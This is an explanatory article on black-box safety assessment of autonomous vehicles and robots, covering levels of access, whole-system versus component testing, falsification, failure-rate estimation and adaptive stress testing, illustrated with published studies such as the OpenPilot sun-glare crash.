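# Black-box safety assessment of autonomous vehicles and robots

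## What a black-box assessment observes and what it leaves unseen

Black-box safety assessment means judging how safe an autonomous vehicle or robot is by testing its behaviour, without examining its software or design. An assessor puts the machine into situations where it could do harm, on a test track or in simulation, and records whether it brakes, how close it comes to a pedestrian and whether it collides. The assessor may be the developer's team, a test service, a researcher or a public authority. The main alternative is white-box verification, in which someone analyses the system's code, the weights of its neural networks (the numbers set during training) or a mathematical model of the system to check that it meets a stated requirement.

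Engineers call a system a "black box" when they study it only through its inputs and outputs. A pocket calculator's inputs are keystrokes and its output is a number. A car is harder to study this way because its inputs are everything around it, its output is a drive that lasts seconds or hours, and each action it takes changes its later inputs.

### The machine and its operating domain

Most descriptions of a self-driving car begin with a chain of parts, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists them in the usual order. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and other sensors collect raw data. Perception software turns the data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and marks where the car can drive. Prediction software forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning software chooses a path, and control software converts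 it into steering, throttle and braking. An end-to-end system replaces the chain with learned software that maps sensor data directly to driving commands. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) also describes hybrids of the two designs.

Whether a car's software is modular or end-to-end isn't always obvious. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, and described it as a fairly standard set of perception, planning and control modules, unlike end-to-end systems. *MoDitector* (2025) gives OpenPilot as its example of an end-to-end system. The software may have changed in between, or the two groups may define "end-to-end" differently. An assessor who tests only the driving can run the same tests either way.

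A mobile robot has much the same parts as an autonomous vehicle but moves more slowly. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot that delivers small packages around an office. The robot drives itself, but a person has to load and unload it. Before any test, the assessor therefore has to decide whether the system under test is the robot alone or the robot together with the people, hardware and remote support it depends on.

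The assessor also has to know the machine's operating domain, which is the set of roads or rooms, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its makers designed it. The term in standards is "operational design domain". Guidance from the University of York takes the term from the standard SAE J3016 and includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day in the domain. ISO's *Road Vehicles* standard for test scenarios adds a common format for describing the domain. The level of detail matters. Hawkins and colleagues point out that listing "walls" for the office robot isn't specific enough, because lidar can fail to detect a see-through wall. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they want children and adults listed separately.

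In *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) note that the conditions in which a product stays safe may differ from the domain its designer states. They use repeated tests to map the safe conditions from outside the system, and try the method on a simulated mobile robot that has to avoid collisions.

### The standard formulation

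The usual mathematical description comes from Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. (Cyber-physical systems are machines in which software controls something physical over time.) It has a system, an environment and a safety property, which is a precise statement that a given bad event does not happen. The assessor acts on the system only through disturbances, meaning anything in the surroundings that a test can vary: a pedestrian's path, another car's braking, the rain, noise in a sensor. A whole run of disturbances, one for each time step, is a disturbance trajectory x. The resulting sequence of states is s, and

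s = f(x).

Suppose a car approaches a crossing and the test sets the pedestrian's velocity every tenth of a second for ten seconds. Then x is a list of 100 velocities, and s lists the positions of the car and the pedestrian at each step. The safety property might be that the distance between them never falls to zero. If the pedestrian walks steadily across and the car stops, s satisfies the property. If the pedestrian hesitates, steps out again and the car hits them, s violates it, and x is a counterexample, which is enough on its own to refute the property.

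A finite test can refute a safety property but not a liveness property, which states that some good event will eventually happen. If a test ends before the car arrives, for example, the car might still have arrived later. The two kinds of property can also conflict, since keeping a car in its garage prevents it from running anyone over but also from reaching its destination.

Weng and colleagues divide f into three parts: a perception function that selects what the machine picks up from its surroundings, a control policy that turns those observations into actions, and the dynamics that turn actions into motion. They use the term "black box" because the assessor knows neither the policy nor the dynamics. The assessor can choose an x, run it and look at s. Suppose two cars both stop for a pedestrian at a crossing, one because it detected a person and predicted the step into the road, the other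 because it brakes for any upright shape near the kerb. A black-box assessment cannot tell the cars apart on any x for which they produce the same s.

An assessor may observe even less than s. In the OpenPilot tests, each simulation returned only the shortest time to collision during the run, which is roughly how many seconds remained before two vehicles would have hit each other if both had continued as they were. The assessor could tell from this number how dangerous the run was, but not why.

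Corso and colleagues assume that the system and its environment stay fixed, so that only disturbances vary. Weng and colleagues likewise assume that the control policy doesn't change during the tests. A software update breaks this assumption because it produces a new f, and the earlier runs are then evidence about the previous version of the car.

Falsification is the search for any disturbance x that makes the system violate the property. An assessor who also has a traffic model, which is a probability distribution p(x) over disturbances in normal operation, can look for the most likely failure or estimate the failure rate.

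Corso and colleagues call all this "validation" to distinguish it from verification. Verification is proving that a system meets its requirements, while validation is making sure that it fulfils its intended purpose in the place where it will operate. Pezze and Young's software-testing textbook similarly defines validation as checking whether software meets the user's real needs, which it can fail to do even when it conforms to its written specification. In the crossing example, a car could satisfy "never touches the pedestrian" on every run by braking so violently that the vehicle behind hits it each time. An assessor who runs the complete vehicle in realistic traffic has a chance to notice this, provided that the test includes a vehicle behind and somebody looks at more than the one property.

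### Black, grey and white boxes

Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. They call it a white box if people can describe it analytically or specify it in a formal modelling language, and a grey box if it lies in between.

A system can be a black box because its design is secret or because it is too large to analyse even when its design is known. The survey gives neural networks as an example of the second case. Researchers have proved properties of small networks by analysing their weights. According to the survey, such proofs are usually out of reach once a network has millions of parameters or more, so assessors have to validate it as a black box. The survey adds that an assessor may treat even a white-box system as a black box if knowing its design does not help.

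People who write about audits of AI models often define black, grey and white boxes differently, by the access the auditor is given. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as designing inputs, submitting them and analysing the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the activity of some neurons. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output), and the freedom to train the model further. Under this definition, a driving network offers white-box access once its owner publishes it, though it can remain a black box indefinitely under the survey's definition because nobody can reason about it.

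The label "black-box" is less confusing when it describes the assessment rather than the machine. A black-box assessment uses only the inputs the assessor gives the system and the system's resulting behaviour. A grey-box assessment also uses some internal information, such as logs, gradients or a partial model. White-box verification analyses the system's code, model or weights.

The simulator needs its own label, because "we tested it as a black box" can describe a system tested in either a grey-box or a black-box simulator. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes a search for likely failures in which the system under test is strictly a black box, but the simulator is a grey box that reveals the probability of each step, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019)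 also treats the simulator as a black box, whose state is hidden from the search.

### The ladder of access

An assessor can have many levels of access between only watching the vehicle or robot from outside and having all of the maker's records. The seven below are roughly in order of how much the maker has to hand over.

1. Watching the vehicle on a track. The assessor can stage a situation, perhaps with a pedestrian dummy, and measure what the real sensors, tyres and brakes do together. Runs are slow and expensive. Cai Huang and Kurniawati (2021), in *An NCAP-like Safety Indicator for Self-Driving Cars*, expect that assessors will manage only a small number of physical trials, and want simulation to supplement them.

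2. Running it in a simulator. The maker can keep the software on its own computers and let the assessor submit disturbances and receive results. Thousands of runs become possible, including ones too dangerous to stage. The maker need not reveal much: the Stanford AI Lab describes a search that found failures of an aircraft collision-avoidance system with no view of the simulator's state, controlling events only through the seed of a random number generator.

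3. Holding a clone of the software. The assessor can now choose the simulator, repeat the tests after each update and run them without the maker watching. Cai Huang and Kurniawati use such runs to learn a predictive model of the car from outside, since the car's policy may not be explicit anywhere. Possession alone may not be enough, though. OpenPilot's source code was public, but its neural networks came in binary form, tied to the product's own hardware. Norden and colleagues had to write a stand-in for the camera driver, supply a clock signal from the simulator and force the control components to run in a fixed order before they could repeat a run reliably.

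4. Resetting its state. If the assessor can restore the moment just before a near miss, they can try a hundred different continuations without driving up to it a hundred times. Methods differ in what they need here. According to Corso and colleagues, general-purpose optimisers need only a score for each complete run, and many reinforcement-learning methods need only to restart from the beginning and step forward. Most path-planning methods need exact replay or a start from a chosen state. If the driving software has a memory, the reset has to restore that too, and not just the positions of the cars.

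5. Reading its logs. Records of what the software detected, predicted and planned can show where in the chain a run went wrong. In one simulated OpenPilot crash, the debugging output showed that sunlight had blinded the camera and that the perception software had correctly reported great uncertainty about the car ahead. The planner made poor use of that uncertainty and accelerated into it. Some of this access may soon have legal backing. UN News (2026) reports that new international rules require automated vehicles to store safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight, although the United Nations (2026) has given states until the end of January 2027 to object to the draft regulation on automated driving.

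6. Reading code and weights. The assessor can study components separately, use gradients to compute which small change to a camera image would do most harm, and attempt a proof where the software is small enough. Casper and colleagues list gradient-based attacks and the study of a network's internal mechanisms among the techniques that querying alone does not allow.

7. Reading development records. Training data, design documents and the maker's own test results allow the assessor to trace a fault to its origin and to choose better tests. If the records show hardly any training images of pedestrians at night, the assessor knows what to stage next.

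The order is only rough. A maker may supply logs but no clone, or share its development records but withhold the weights. Researchers also classify source code differently. Casper and colleagues count it among the development records, which they call "outside-the-box" access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes it in white-box access. An assessment can include the first four steps and remain black-box, because none of them requires the assessor to know anything about how the vehicle arrives at its actions.

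*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares levels of access by how close each brings an auditor to being able to reproduce the system from scratch, leaving resources aside. Stronger access brings the auditor closer, which helps explain why makers resist granting it. The paper also argues that any audit of an AI system should have at least black-box access, because it yields evidence about the particular system being audited.

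### Two invented cases

An assessment is black-box if it relies only on the system's observed behavior, even when the code is public. For example, a test service could download a car's published code and weights, run the software through 10,000 simulated crossings and count the collisions without reading the code. The count would be the same if the code were secret. If the service then read the code to find out why the car hit people in the rain, only the diagnosis would depend on inside information. Norden and colleagues measured OpenPilot's failures from outside, then used their access to the code to investigate them.

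A car's maker might keep its code secret but send the assessor a log of every test, listing each object the car detected and the confidence of each detection. If the assessor notices that confidence drops at dusk and schedules more runs then, the assessment is grey-box, even though the maker discloses far less than the maker of the open-source car does. If the assessor had ignored the logs and judged the car only by its movements, the assessment would have been black-box. Logs of only the car's position and speed would have been convenient but would have given the assessor no inside information, because an outside camera could have measured both.

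What the maker publishes therefore doesn't determine the kind of assessment. The report of a test has to state what the assessor actually used.

### Two kinds of opacity

An assessment can also be opaque to the buyers, passengers, insurers, officials and other road users who rely on its result. This is separate from the vehicle's opacity to the assessor, and either can exist without the other. An authority might read all of a car's code but publish only that the car passed, while a university might test a car with no access to its internal workings and publish every disturbance it tried, along with the recordings.

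The University of York's *System-level verification* guidance, written by a team at the Australian National University, describes a rating that relies as little as possible on the robot's inner workings. It also proposes hiding most of the rating method from consumers, who would learn what the number means but not how the assessor computed it. Car buyers already use grades this way from the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), a long-running scheme of crash and safety tests. Even the testers could work without knowing how the test software generates dangerous situations, if someone else had fixed the settings.

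A grade published without its method doesn't show buyers how broadly the result applies, though there is a reasonable case for publishing only the grade, since few buyers want to study statistics before choosing a car. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes graded assurance levels for audits of AI companies for a similar reason: at the lower levels the auditor relies more on information from the company itself, and people who use the result need to know that. Both works are about AI models and their developers, but their reasoning applies fairly well to vehicles. A buyer who sees only the grade can't tell whether "no collisions" means 50 dry daylight runs on a track or a million simulated runs in all weathers,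 or whether the software tested was last year's or the current version.

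## Why assess the whole vehicle or robot instead of its parts

The case for testing a complete machine from outside rests on four premises:

1. Safety belongs to the whole machine in its surroundings, so good results for its parts don't establish it.
2. The machine's internals are often too complex to understand or too secret to see.
3. Tests from outside can measure the machine's risk.
4. An assessor can repeat such tests after each change to the machine.

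Norden and colleagues use all four claims to argue for black-box tests of vehicles. The claim about safety gives assessors a reason to test the whole car, but they need the claim about complexity and secrecy to justify not looking inside it. This section discusses those two claims, and the next sections examine whether outside tests can measure risk and whether assessors can keep repeating the tests.

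### The sun-blinded OpenPilot crash

Norden and colleagues put OpenPilot into simulated highway traffic with five other vehicles and varied the weather and the other drivers' behaviour. One simulation produced the sun-glare crash mentioned earlier, and OpenPilot's debugging output shows how it happened.

Early in the run, the perception software located the car ahead with little uncertainty. Then the sun blinded the camera. The software's best estimate of the other car's position moved well forward, and the software correctly reported that this estimate was now very uncertain. OpenPilot's planner uses model-predictive control: it repeatedly computes the best path for the next few seconds subject to constraints, such as staying clear of other vehicles. Those constraints relied on the best estimate and made too little allowance for its uncertainty. The planner therefore treated the road ahead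 as open, and OpenPilot accelerated into the other car.

Suppose the car ahead is 20 metres away and the blinded software reports 40 metres, give or take 25. Given the same report, a planner that relies only on the 40-metre estimate speeds up, while one that allows for the car being as close as 15 metres brakes.

Neither module failed badly on its own. A tester examining only the perception software might have credited it for reporting that visibility was very poor, and a tester who gave the planner accurate positions would have seen it plan safe paths. Norden and colleagues conclude that investigating either module in isolation cannot reveal this kind of failure. That is slightly too strong, since a tester could deliberately give the planner very uncertain positions. But the tester would have to think of doing so and know what the perception software reports in blinding sun. Norden and colleagues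 still call the vision software one of the causes of the crash.

The researchers could explain the crash only because they read the debugging output, which a black-box assessor would not have. When they sorted the failures by test conditions alone, they got four groups, divided by sun or rain and by high or low relative speed, and at first glance perception seemed to be the main cause. An assessor with only that evidence would have found the crash but might well have told the maker to fix only the vision software. The debugging output pointed to another repair, making the planner more cautious when perception is uncertain. The crash is therefore a good reason to test the whole car while still examining its internals.

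*Txt2Sce* (2025) describes a simpler fault of this kind in Autoware, an open-source driving system. In some runs the car never set off, although a valid path existed, because the path reached the control modules late and they could not recover from the delay. This fault also lay in how planning and control worked together.

### Small errors that add up

Testers can compare part-level and whole-system testing directly by putting the same driving network through both. In an offline (or open-loop) test, the network receives a fixed series of images, and the tester compares each steering angle it produces with the correct one. In an online (or closed-loop) test, the network steers a car, so each steering angle affects the next image.

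Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested three publicly available steering networks offline and online in 90 simulated scenarios. A network passed offline if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and online if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane. The two results disagreed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios, depending on the network. In all but two of these disagreements, the network passed offline and failed online.

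Rough geometry shows how this can happen. At 30 km/h, a car heading 2.5 degrees off course drifts a metre to one side in about 2.7 seconds, or 22 metres of travel. A one-degree error would pass the offline test easily, but if it is always in the same direction and nothing corrects it, the car drifts a metre in about seven seconds. In one of the study's scenarios, the error stayed below one degree on every image, and the car still strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, in which the cheaper offline test would be enough. None of the rules they found was more than 71% accurate at predicting agreement.

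Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the comparison in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* and came to a different conclusion. They objected that the earlier study averaged the error over a whole drive, which hides large errors just before a failure. When they measured the error only on the images leading up to each failure, offline and online results agreed in 94% and 100% of simulated cases for the two networks they tested, and in 83% and 86% of cases on a small radio-controlled car. When they averaged over the whole drive, the offline test missed 11 of 18 failures for one network and 9 of 18 for the other.

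The replication is good evidence that a network's outputs contain signs of a coming failure. But an assessor still needs the online test, because Stocco and colleagues could identify the images that preceded a failure only after the car had failed.

The evidence is also mixed for newer end-to-end systems. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores of systems tested on both an open-loop and a closed-loop benchmark. The traditional open-loop measure is the distance between the system's planned path and the path a human driver took. It predicted closed-loop scores only weakly, with a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven systems (−1 would be perfect, because a smaller distance is meant to be better). A newer open-loop score, which checks the planned path for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, had a rank correlation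 of 0.90 with closed-loop scores across eight systems.

Even then, the ranking changed. SafeDrive had the best open-loop collision score of the eight systems but came fifth in closed-loop driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. This is weaker evidence about safety than it seems, because the closed-loop score combines avoiding crashes with reaching the destination, so a slow but safe car loses points. Eight systems is also a small sample.

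*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores diverge. In an open-loop test, the system never has to recover from its own mistakes, other road users don't react to it, and a good path can lose marks for differing from the human driver's. The survey recommends that developers report at least one score of each kind.

### Large errors that come to nothing

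An error in one component can also have no effect on how the car drives. Much of the evidence comes from security researchers, who try to fool perception software and then check what the car does.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested published methods of altering stop signs so that detection software misses them. Across five pairings of method and detector, the average success rate ranged from 5% to 71%. They then fed these detection results into a simulated driving system with tracking, planning and control, and ran it at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The car didn't run any stop signs. The attacks seldom worked at the distances that mattered, so the car was always tracking the sign before it had to start braking. When the researchers designed an attack around the whole driving system, violations rose by around 70%.

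*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) identifies another reason why such attacks fail. Commercial sign-recognition systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. Suppose an attack has a 70% chance of hiding a sign from each of ten independent detection attempts. The chance of hiding it every time is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The same memory makes false detections worse. If each attempt has a 5% chance of detecting a sign that isn't there, and one detection is enough to make the car respond, the car will respond wrongly in about 40% of cases over ten attempts. An assessor who considered only the detector's error rates would be misled in both cases.

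How long an error lasts also matters. In simulations by Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (*Dynamic Deception*, 2026), pedestrians wore clothing patterned to look like a stop sign to perception software. A single pedestrian influenced the software but did not stop the car in any of ten runs. Two pedestrians standing still had no effect on the car's driving, but two who kept the pattern in view by walking alongside the car made it stop completely in up to half of the runs.

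The planner's safety margins can also keep an error from affecting how the car drives. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) reports attacks on cars that share sensor data. In one run, false data about a car cutting in got through both perception and prediction, but the phantom car was far enough ahead that the attacked car held its speed. In other runs, the attacks led to needless braking or a collision.

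*MoDitector* measures how often module errors cause the whole system to fail in Pylot, a driving system made of separate modules. Of the smallest module errors, 1–3% led to a system failure. At the largest error size, 19% of perception errors, 31% of planning errors and 45% of prediction errors did. In the same study, two existing black-box search tools ran on Pylot for six hours each and found 363 failures in total. Of these, 237 did not fit the pattern of one module going wrong while the others worked.

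Perception still matters a great deal. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) points out that a planner can't reliably avoid an obstacle that perception has missed, misplaced or made too small, unless it always drives overcautiously. The same work reduced an end-to-end system's collision rate by improving its perception of the objects most important to safety. But better detection alone can't prevent all collisions. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), 71–85% of collisions were with objects the system had detected, and only 10.6–20.7% were with objects it had missed.

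Scores for parts carry some information about safety, but an assessor can't tell from a part's error rate how many of its errors will affect the behavior of the vehicle or robot, or whether errors that look harmless will add up to a hazard.

### What tests of parts do better

Testing parts usually takes much less time and computing power. Each online scenario took Ul Haq and colleagues up to half an hour on a desktop computer, while an offline test only has to run the network over stored images. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed testing experts at nine companies. Nearly all of the experts described starting with models and software and working up to hardware and complete vehicles. The early tests are easy to run in large numbers and make faults easier to isolate, and the later ones show how the parts behave together.

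Knowledge of the parts also helps engineers find the causes of failures. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the planning code of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and extracted 80 possible transitions between situations such as following a lane and turning at traffic lights. They used these to build 20,635 tests, which produced 520 hazardous behaviours. By examining Apollo's internal messages, they traced these behaviours to 15 root causes. They patched four of the causes, and the hazards went away. They still ran the complete driving system in every test, and used their knowledge of the planner to choose tests and explain results. An assessor with access to the code can likewise test the whole vehicle while using knowledge of its parts.

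A part-level test can also account for the consequences of errors. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that standard detection scores treat all errors equally, and proposes scoring each error by the effort the car would need to avoid a collision. Missing a van in the car's own lane would then count for much more than missing one parked behind a fence.

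### When results for parts can be combined

Engineers can sometimes work out the safety of the whole from its parts if they write down what each part assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning. For example, a car passing a row of parked vehicles might have perception software that guarantees to locate each vehicle to within 0.5 metres. The planner assumes that accuracy and guarantees a path at least 2 metres from every reported position. The control software guarantees to follow the path to within 0.3 metres. Engineers can then calculate, without driving the car, that it will always pass at a distance of at least 2 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 metres.

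The conclusion is valid if each guarantee is at least as strong as the assumption that relies on it, the guarantees hold throughout the operating domain, and the written terms cover everything that passes between the parts, including delays and uncertainty. Comparing such terms might have exposed the OpenPilot fault before any crash. With the sun shining into the camera, the perception software could guarantee only that the other car was somewhere within a wide range, but the planner needed a nearly correct best estimate.

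The reasoning breaks down when any of those conditions fails. If the terms for Autoware's planner and control modules had covered a path's content but not when it arrived, both modules could have met them and the car would still not have moved. The offline tests showed that a guarantee about the average steering error is too weak to keep a car in its lane. Feedback also causes trouble because a small control error moves the camera, so the perception guarantee has to hold from wherever the car ends up, not only where it was tested.

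For learned perception software, a realistic guarantee is usually a probability, and the parts then have to be combined with conditional probabilities. Let p be the share of hazards on which perception fails. Let a be the planner's failure rate when perception is right, and b its failure rate when perception is wrong. The chance that the car mishandles a hazard is

(1 − p)a + pb.

If perception makes an error with probability p = 0.001, and the planner fails with probability a = 0.0001 when its inputs are accurate and b = 0.5 when they are wrong, the overall failure probability is about 0.0006. These values are invented, but the result is six times what a test of the planner with accurate inputs would find. Testing perception gives p and testing the planner with accurate inputs gives a, but neither test gives b. Measuring b requires running the planner on the errors that this particular perception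 software makes.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) combines failure rates in this way. With the values in that study, a mattered most because perception failures were rare, whereas b matters most in the invented example. To tell which matters most in a real car, an assessor needs evidence about how its parts fail together.

### Complexity and secrecy

One reason to assess the whole vehicle or robot is that its internals can be complex and hard to inspect. End-to-end systems are the clearest case because they have few separate parts. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on modular systems partly because many debugging techniques need access to internal modules, while debugging an end-to-end system is largely a matter of general neural-network analysis. Modular systems are also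 hard to debug. A single scenario can call each module hundreds or thousands of times, and every output affects later inputs, so the original fault may have occurred much earlier in the run.

Some end-to-end systems still have intermediate outputs that researchers can inspect. UniAD, one of the systems in the collision study above, passes a list of tracked objects to its later stages, so they could check whether it had detected the object it hit. How strongly a system's complexity supports black-box testing therefore depends on its design.

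Secrecy is a more practical reason to assess the whole system. Norden and colleagues think makers are more likely to cooperate with regulators and outside testers if a test reveals nothing about a system's design. Their own tests revealed almost nothing about the design, since each run returned only the shortest time to collision. The managing director of a small automotive company in Japan told Song and colleagues that developers rarely share comparable results, sensor configurations or evaluation procedures. Interviewees suggested that common benchmarks could make systems comparable without forcing companies to disclose proprietary technology.

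A black-box test still reveals something about the system. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that returning more measurements per run leaks more information, and Cai Huang and Kurniawati's method deliberately learns a predictive model of a car from its behaviour. Secrecy also explains only why a maker might agree to a black-box test. It gives a buyer or an authority no reason to think the test is as informative as one with access to the internals. An assessor should accept a maker's logs if the maker is willing to share them.

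### Where the system ends

A test meant to cover the whole system can still miss parts of it. Norden and colleagues left out OpenPilot's driver monitoring, which disengages the system when the driver looks away, and let the simulator handle the low-level task of following the planned path. They also left out radar, because the simulator had no model of it, and they caution that a car with radar might have avoided some of the crashes. The crash in which the sun blinded OpenPilot therefore involved a camera-only version with no driver to intervene.

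The software an assessor tests may also differ from the software on the road. An engineer in Song and colleagues' study said that neural networks can behave differently after a company converts and compresses them to run on a vehicle's computer. Tests of the development version may therefore not show how the deployed vehicle behaves.

Maps raise a similar problem. Apollo relies on a detailed map of lanes, their connections and the positions of traffic signals, which developers typically make by annotating the simulator's map. Kim and colleagues found that missing annotations limited which of Apollo's transitions they could test. On a real road, a traffic signal missing from the map could change what the car does, just as a software fault could.

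A workable rule is to count something as part of the system if it affects how the machine behaves in normal use and the maker or operator controls it. Anything else that affects the machine is a disturbance. By this rule, a map that the maker supplies belongs to the system, and roadworks that make it outdated are a disturbance. In cars that share sensor data, the software that decides whether to trust a message belongs to the system, and a false message from a stranger's car is a disturbance.

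Remote operators are part of the system whenever the vehicle depends on them. Suppose a driverless taxi stops at a junction where the traffic lights have failed and requests help. An operator who is watching only that taxi during a test answers in five seconds, but an operator looking after 30 taxis in service takes two minutes, while traffic swerves around the stationary car. To assess the safety of the service, the test would have to use realistic staffing, and some runs should cut the connection to the operator altogether.

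Maintenance is harder to include because its effects appear over months. A test vehicle usually has a clean camera and good brakes. The assessor can vary their condition between runs, for example by putting dirt on the lens or fitting worn brake pads. Alternatively, the assessor can state that the result applies only to vehicles that meet a given maintenance schedule, but then somebody has to check that the operator follows it.

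## How failures are found and counted from outside

Once an assessor has decided what belongs to the system under test, they can look for its failures in three ways, which Corso and colleagues treat as separate tasks, each with its own formula. As before, x is a disturbance trajectory, f(x) is the resulting sequence of states and p(x) is the traffic model. The letter ψ stands for the safety property.

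Falsification means finding any failure at all:

find x such that f(x) violates ψ.

Most-likely-failure analysis means finding the failure with the highest probability in normal traffic:

maximise p(x) over all x for which f(x) violates ψ.

Failure-rate estimation means working out how often the system fails when disturbances occur as often as they do in normal traffic:

P = E[1{f(x) violates ψ}], with x drawn from p(x).

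The term 1{…} is 1 if a run fails and 0 otherwise, so its average, P, is the share of runs that fail.

At a pedestrian crossing, falsification might find a failure in which someone sprints out, stops dead and runs backwards into the car's path. The most likely failure might involve someone who hesitates at the kerb and then steps out. An estimate of the failure rate might be one collision in 10,000 crossings. Falsification doesn't need a traffic model, but the other two tasks do, and a poor model will make their results poor.

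### Scores that guide the search

Nearly every run of a good system ends safely, and knowing only that a run passed doesn't help an assessor choose the next test. Search methods therefore use a score that falls as a run becomes more dangerous. For collisions with a pedestrian, a common score is the miss distance, which is the closest the car came to the pedestrian. If the car misses by 4 metres when the pedestrian hesitates for half a second and by 2.5 metres when they hesitate for a full second, a longer hesitation is worth trying next.

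For more complicated safety properties, engineers often use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation: two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. If h and v are the two separations, the property is

always not (h < 500 and v < 100).

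The robustness of a formula measures how far a run stays from violating it. For this formula, it is the lowest value during the run of

max(h − 500, v − 100).

Suppose that at the worst moment the aircraft are 400 feet apart horizontally and 160 feet apart vertically. The robustness is max(−100, 60) = 60, so the property holds with 60 feet to spare. If the vertical separation were 80 feet, the robustness would be −20 and the run would be a failure. For the property that a car never touches a pedestrian, robustness is the miss distance.

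Robustness can be a poor guide when one quantity has much larger values than another. While the aircraft are 10,000 feet apart horizontally, the score is 9,500 at almost any vertical separation, so the score doesn't show whether changing altitude helps. Rescaling the quantities can fix this if the assessor knows their usual ranges. Miss distance ignores speed, so a pedestrian standing half a metre from a parked car gets a very low score despite being in no danger. Norden and colleagues avoided this by scoring runs by time to collision instead.

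### Searching with optimisers

A score turns falsification into a minimisation problem that general-purpose optimisers can work on without knowledge of the system's internals. Simulated annealing makes random changes to the disturbances and keeps those that lower the score. It sometimes keeps a change that raises the score, so that it can leave a region where no small change leads to a crash. Evolutionary algorithms combine and alter the most dangerous runs found so far. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores and uses it to choose the next run, which is useful when simulations are slow.

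*Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) applied this kind of search to a factory. A simulated worker carries parts to a robot arm, which processes them and loads them onto a mobile robot. The worker can walk, pick up, wait or put down, and performs six of these actions in a row, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. Removing the impossible ones, such as those where the worker puts down a part before picking one up, left 266. The worker's walking speed and where they put the part down could also vary.

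In one study, researchers built safety flaws into a robot system for a search to find. They gave each run a risk score, which is zero while the robot moves slowly. If the robot moves fast, the score rises as the robot gets closer to the worker. If the robot touches the worker, the score is 1 plus the contact force divided by the permitted limit. A run counted as hazardous if its score exceeded 1.7, meaning that the force was above 70% of the limit.

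The search first ran sequences with the worker moving normally, starting with those closest to the correct workflow. An optimiser then adjusted the worker's speed and the part's position in the riskiest sequences. With 500 simulations, the search found an average of 34 hazardous sequences, compared with 26.7 for random testing. With 300, it found 16.9, compared with 17.2, probably because the first stage used 180 of the runs and left only 120 for the optimiser. A variant that chose sequences with probability proportional to their risk did worse than random testing with both 300 and 500 simulations. A guided search can therefore have no advantage when few simulations are available, so an assessor should compare it with random testing before relying on it.

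### Adaptive stress testing

The optimisers described above treat a run as one long list of numbers, and the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the length of the run. Reinforcement learning instead builds the run step by step. A program chooses a disturbance, observes what it can of the result, chooses another and receives a reward. Over many runs, it learns which choices lead to high rewards.

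Adaptive stress testing uses this approach to look for the most likely failure. In the version that Corso and colleagues describe, the program receives log p(x) as a reward for each disturbance it chooses, which is a large negative number if the disturbance is very unlikely, and a heavy penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward is the most probable. Suppose one collision requires a single wild sprint with a log-probability of −20, and another requires three slight hesitations at −3 each. The hesitations total −9, so the program learns to choose them.

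Adaptive stress testing was first used on aircraft. Researchers on the validation team for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners, obtained prototypes from the US Federal Aviation Administration while the agency was still developing it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how they searched simulated encounters involving two or three aircraft for the most likely near-collisions and reported them to the developers.

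*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. The program controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. It lost 10,000 points for a run without a collision, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end, so it learned to bring the two closer together even from early failed attempts. The simple driving model under test ignored anyone who wasn't yet in the road, and the program exploited this to cause collisions. Deep reinforcement learning found more probable collisions than a tree search did, and used fewer simulation steps.

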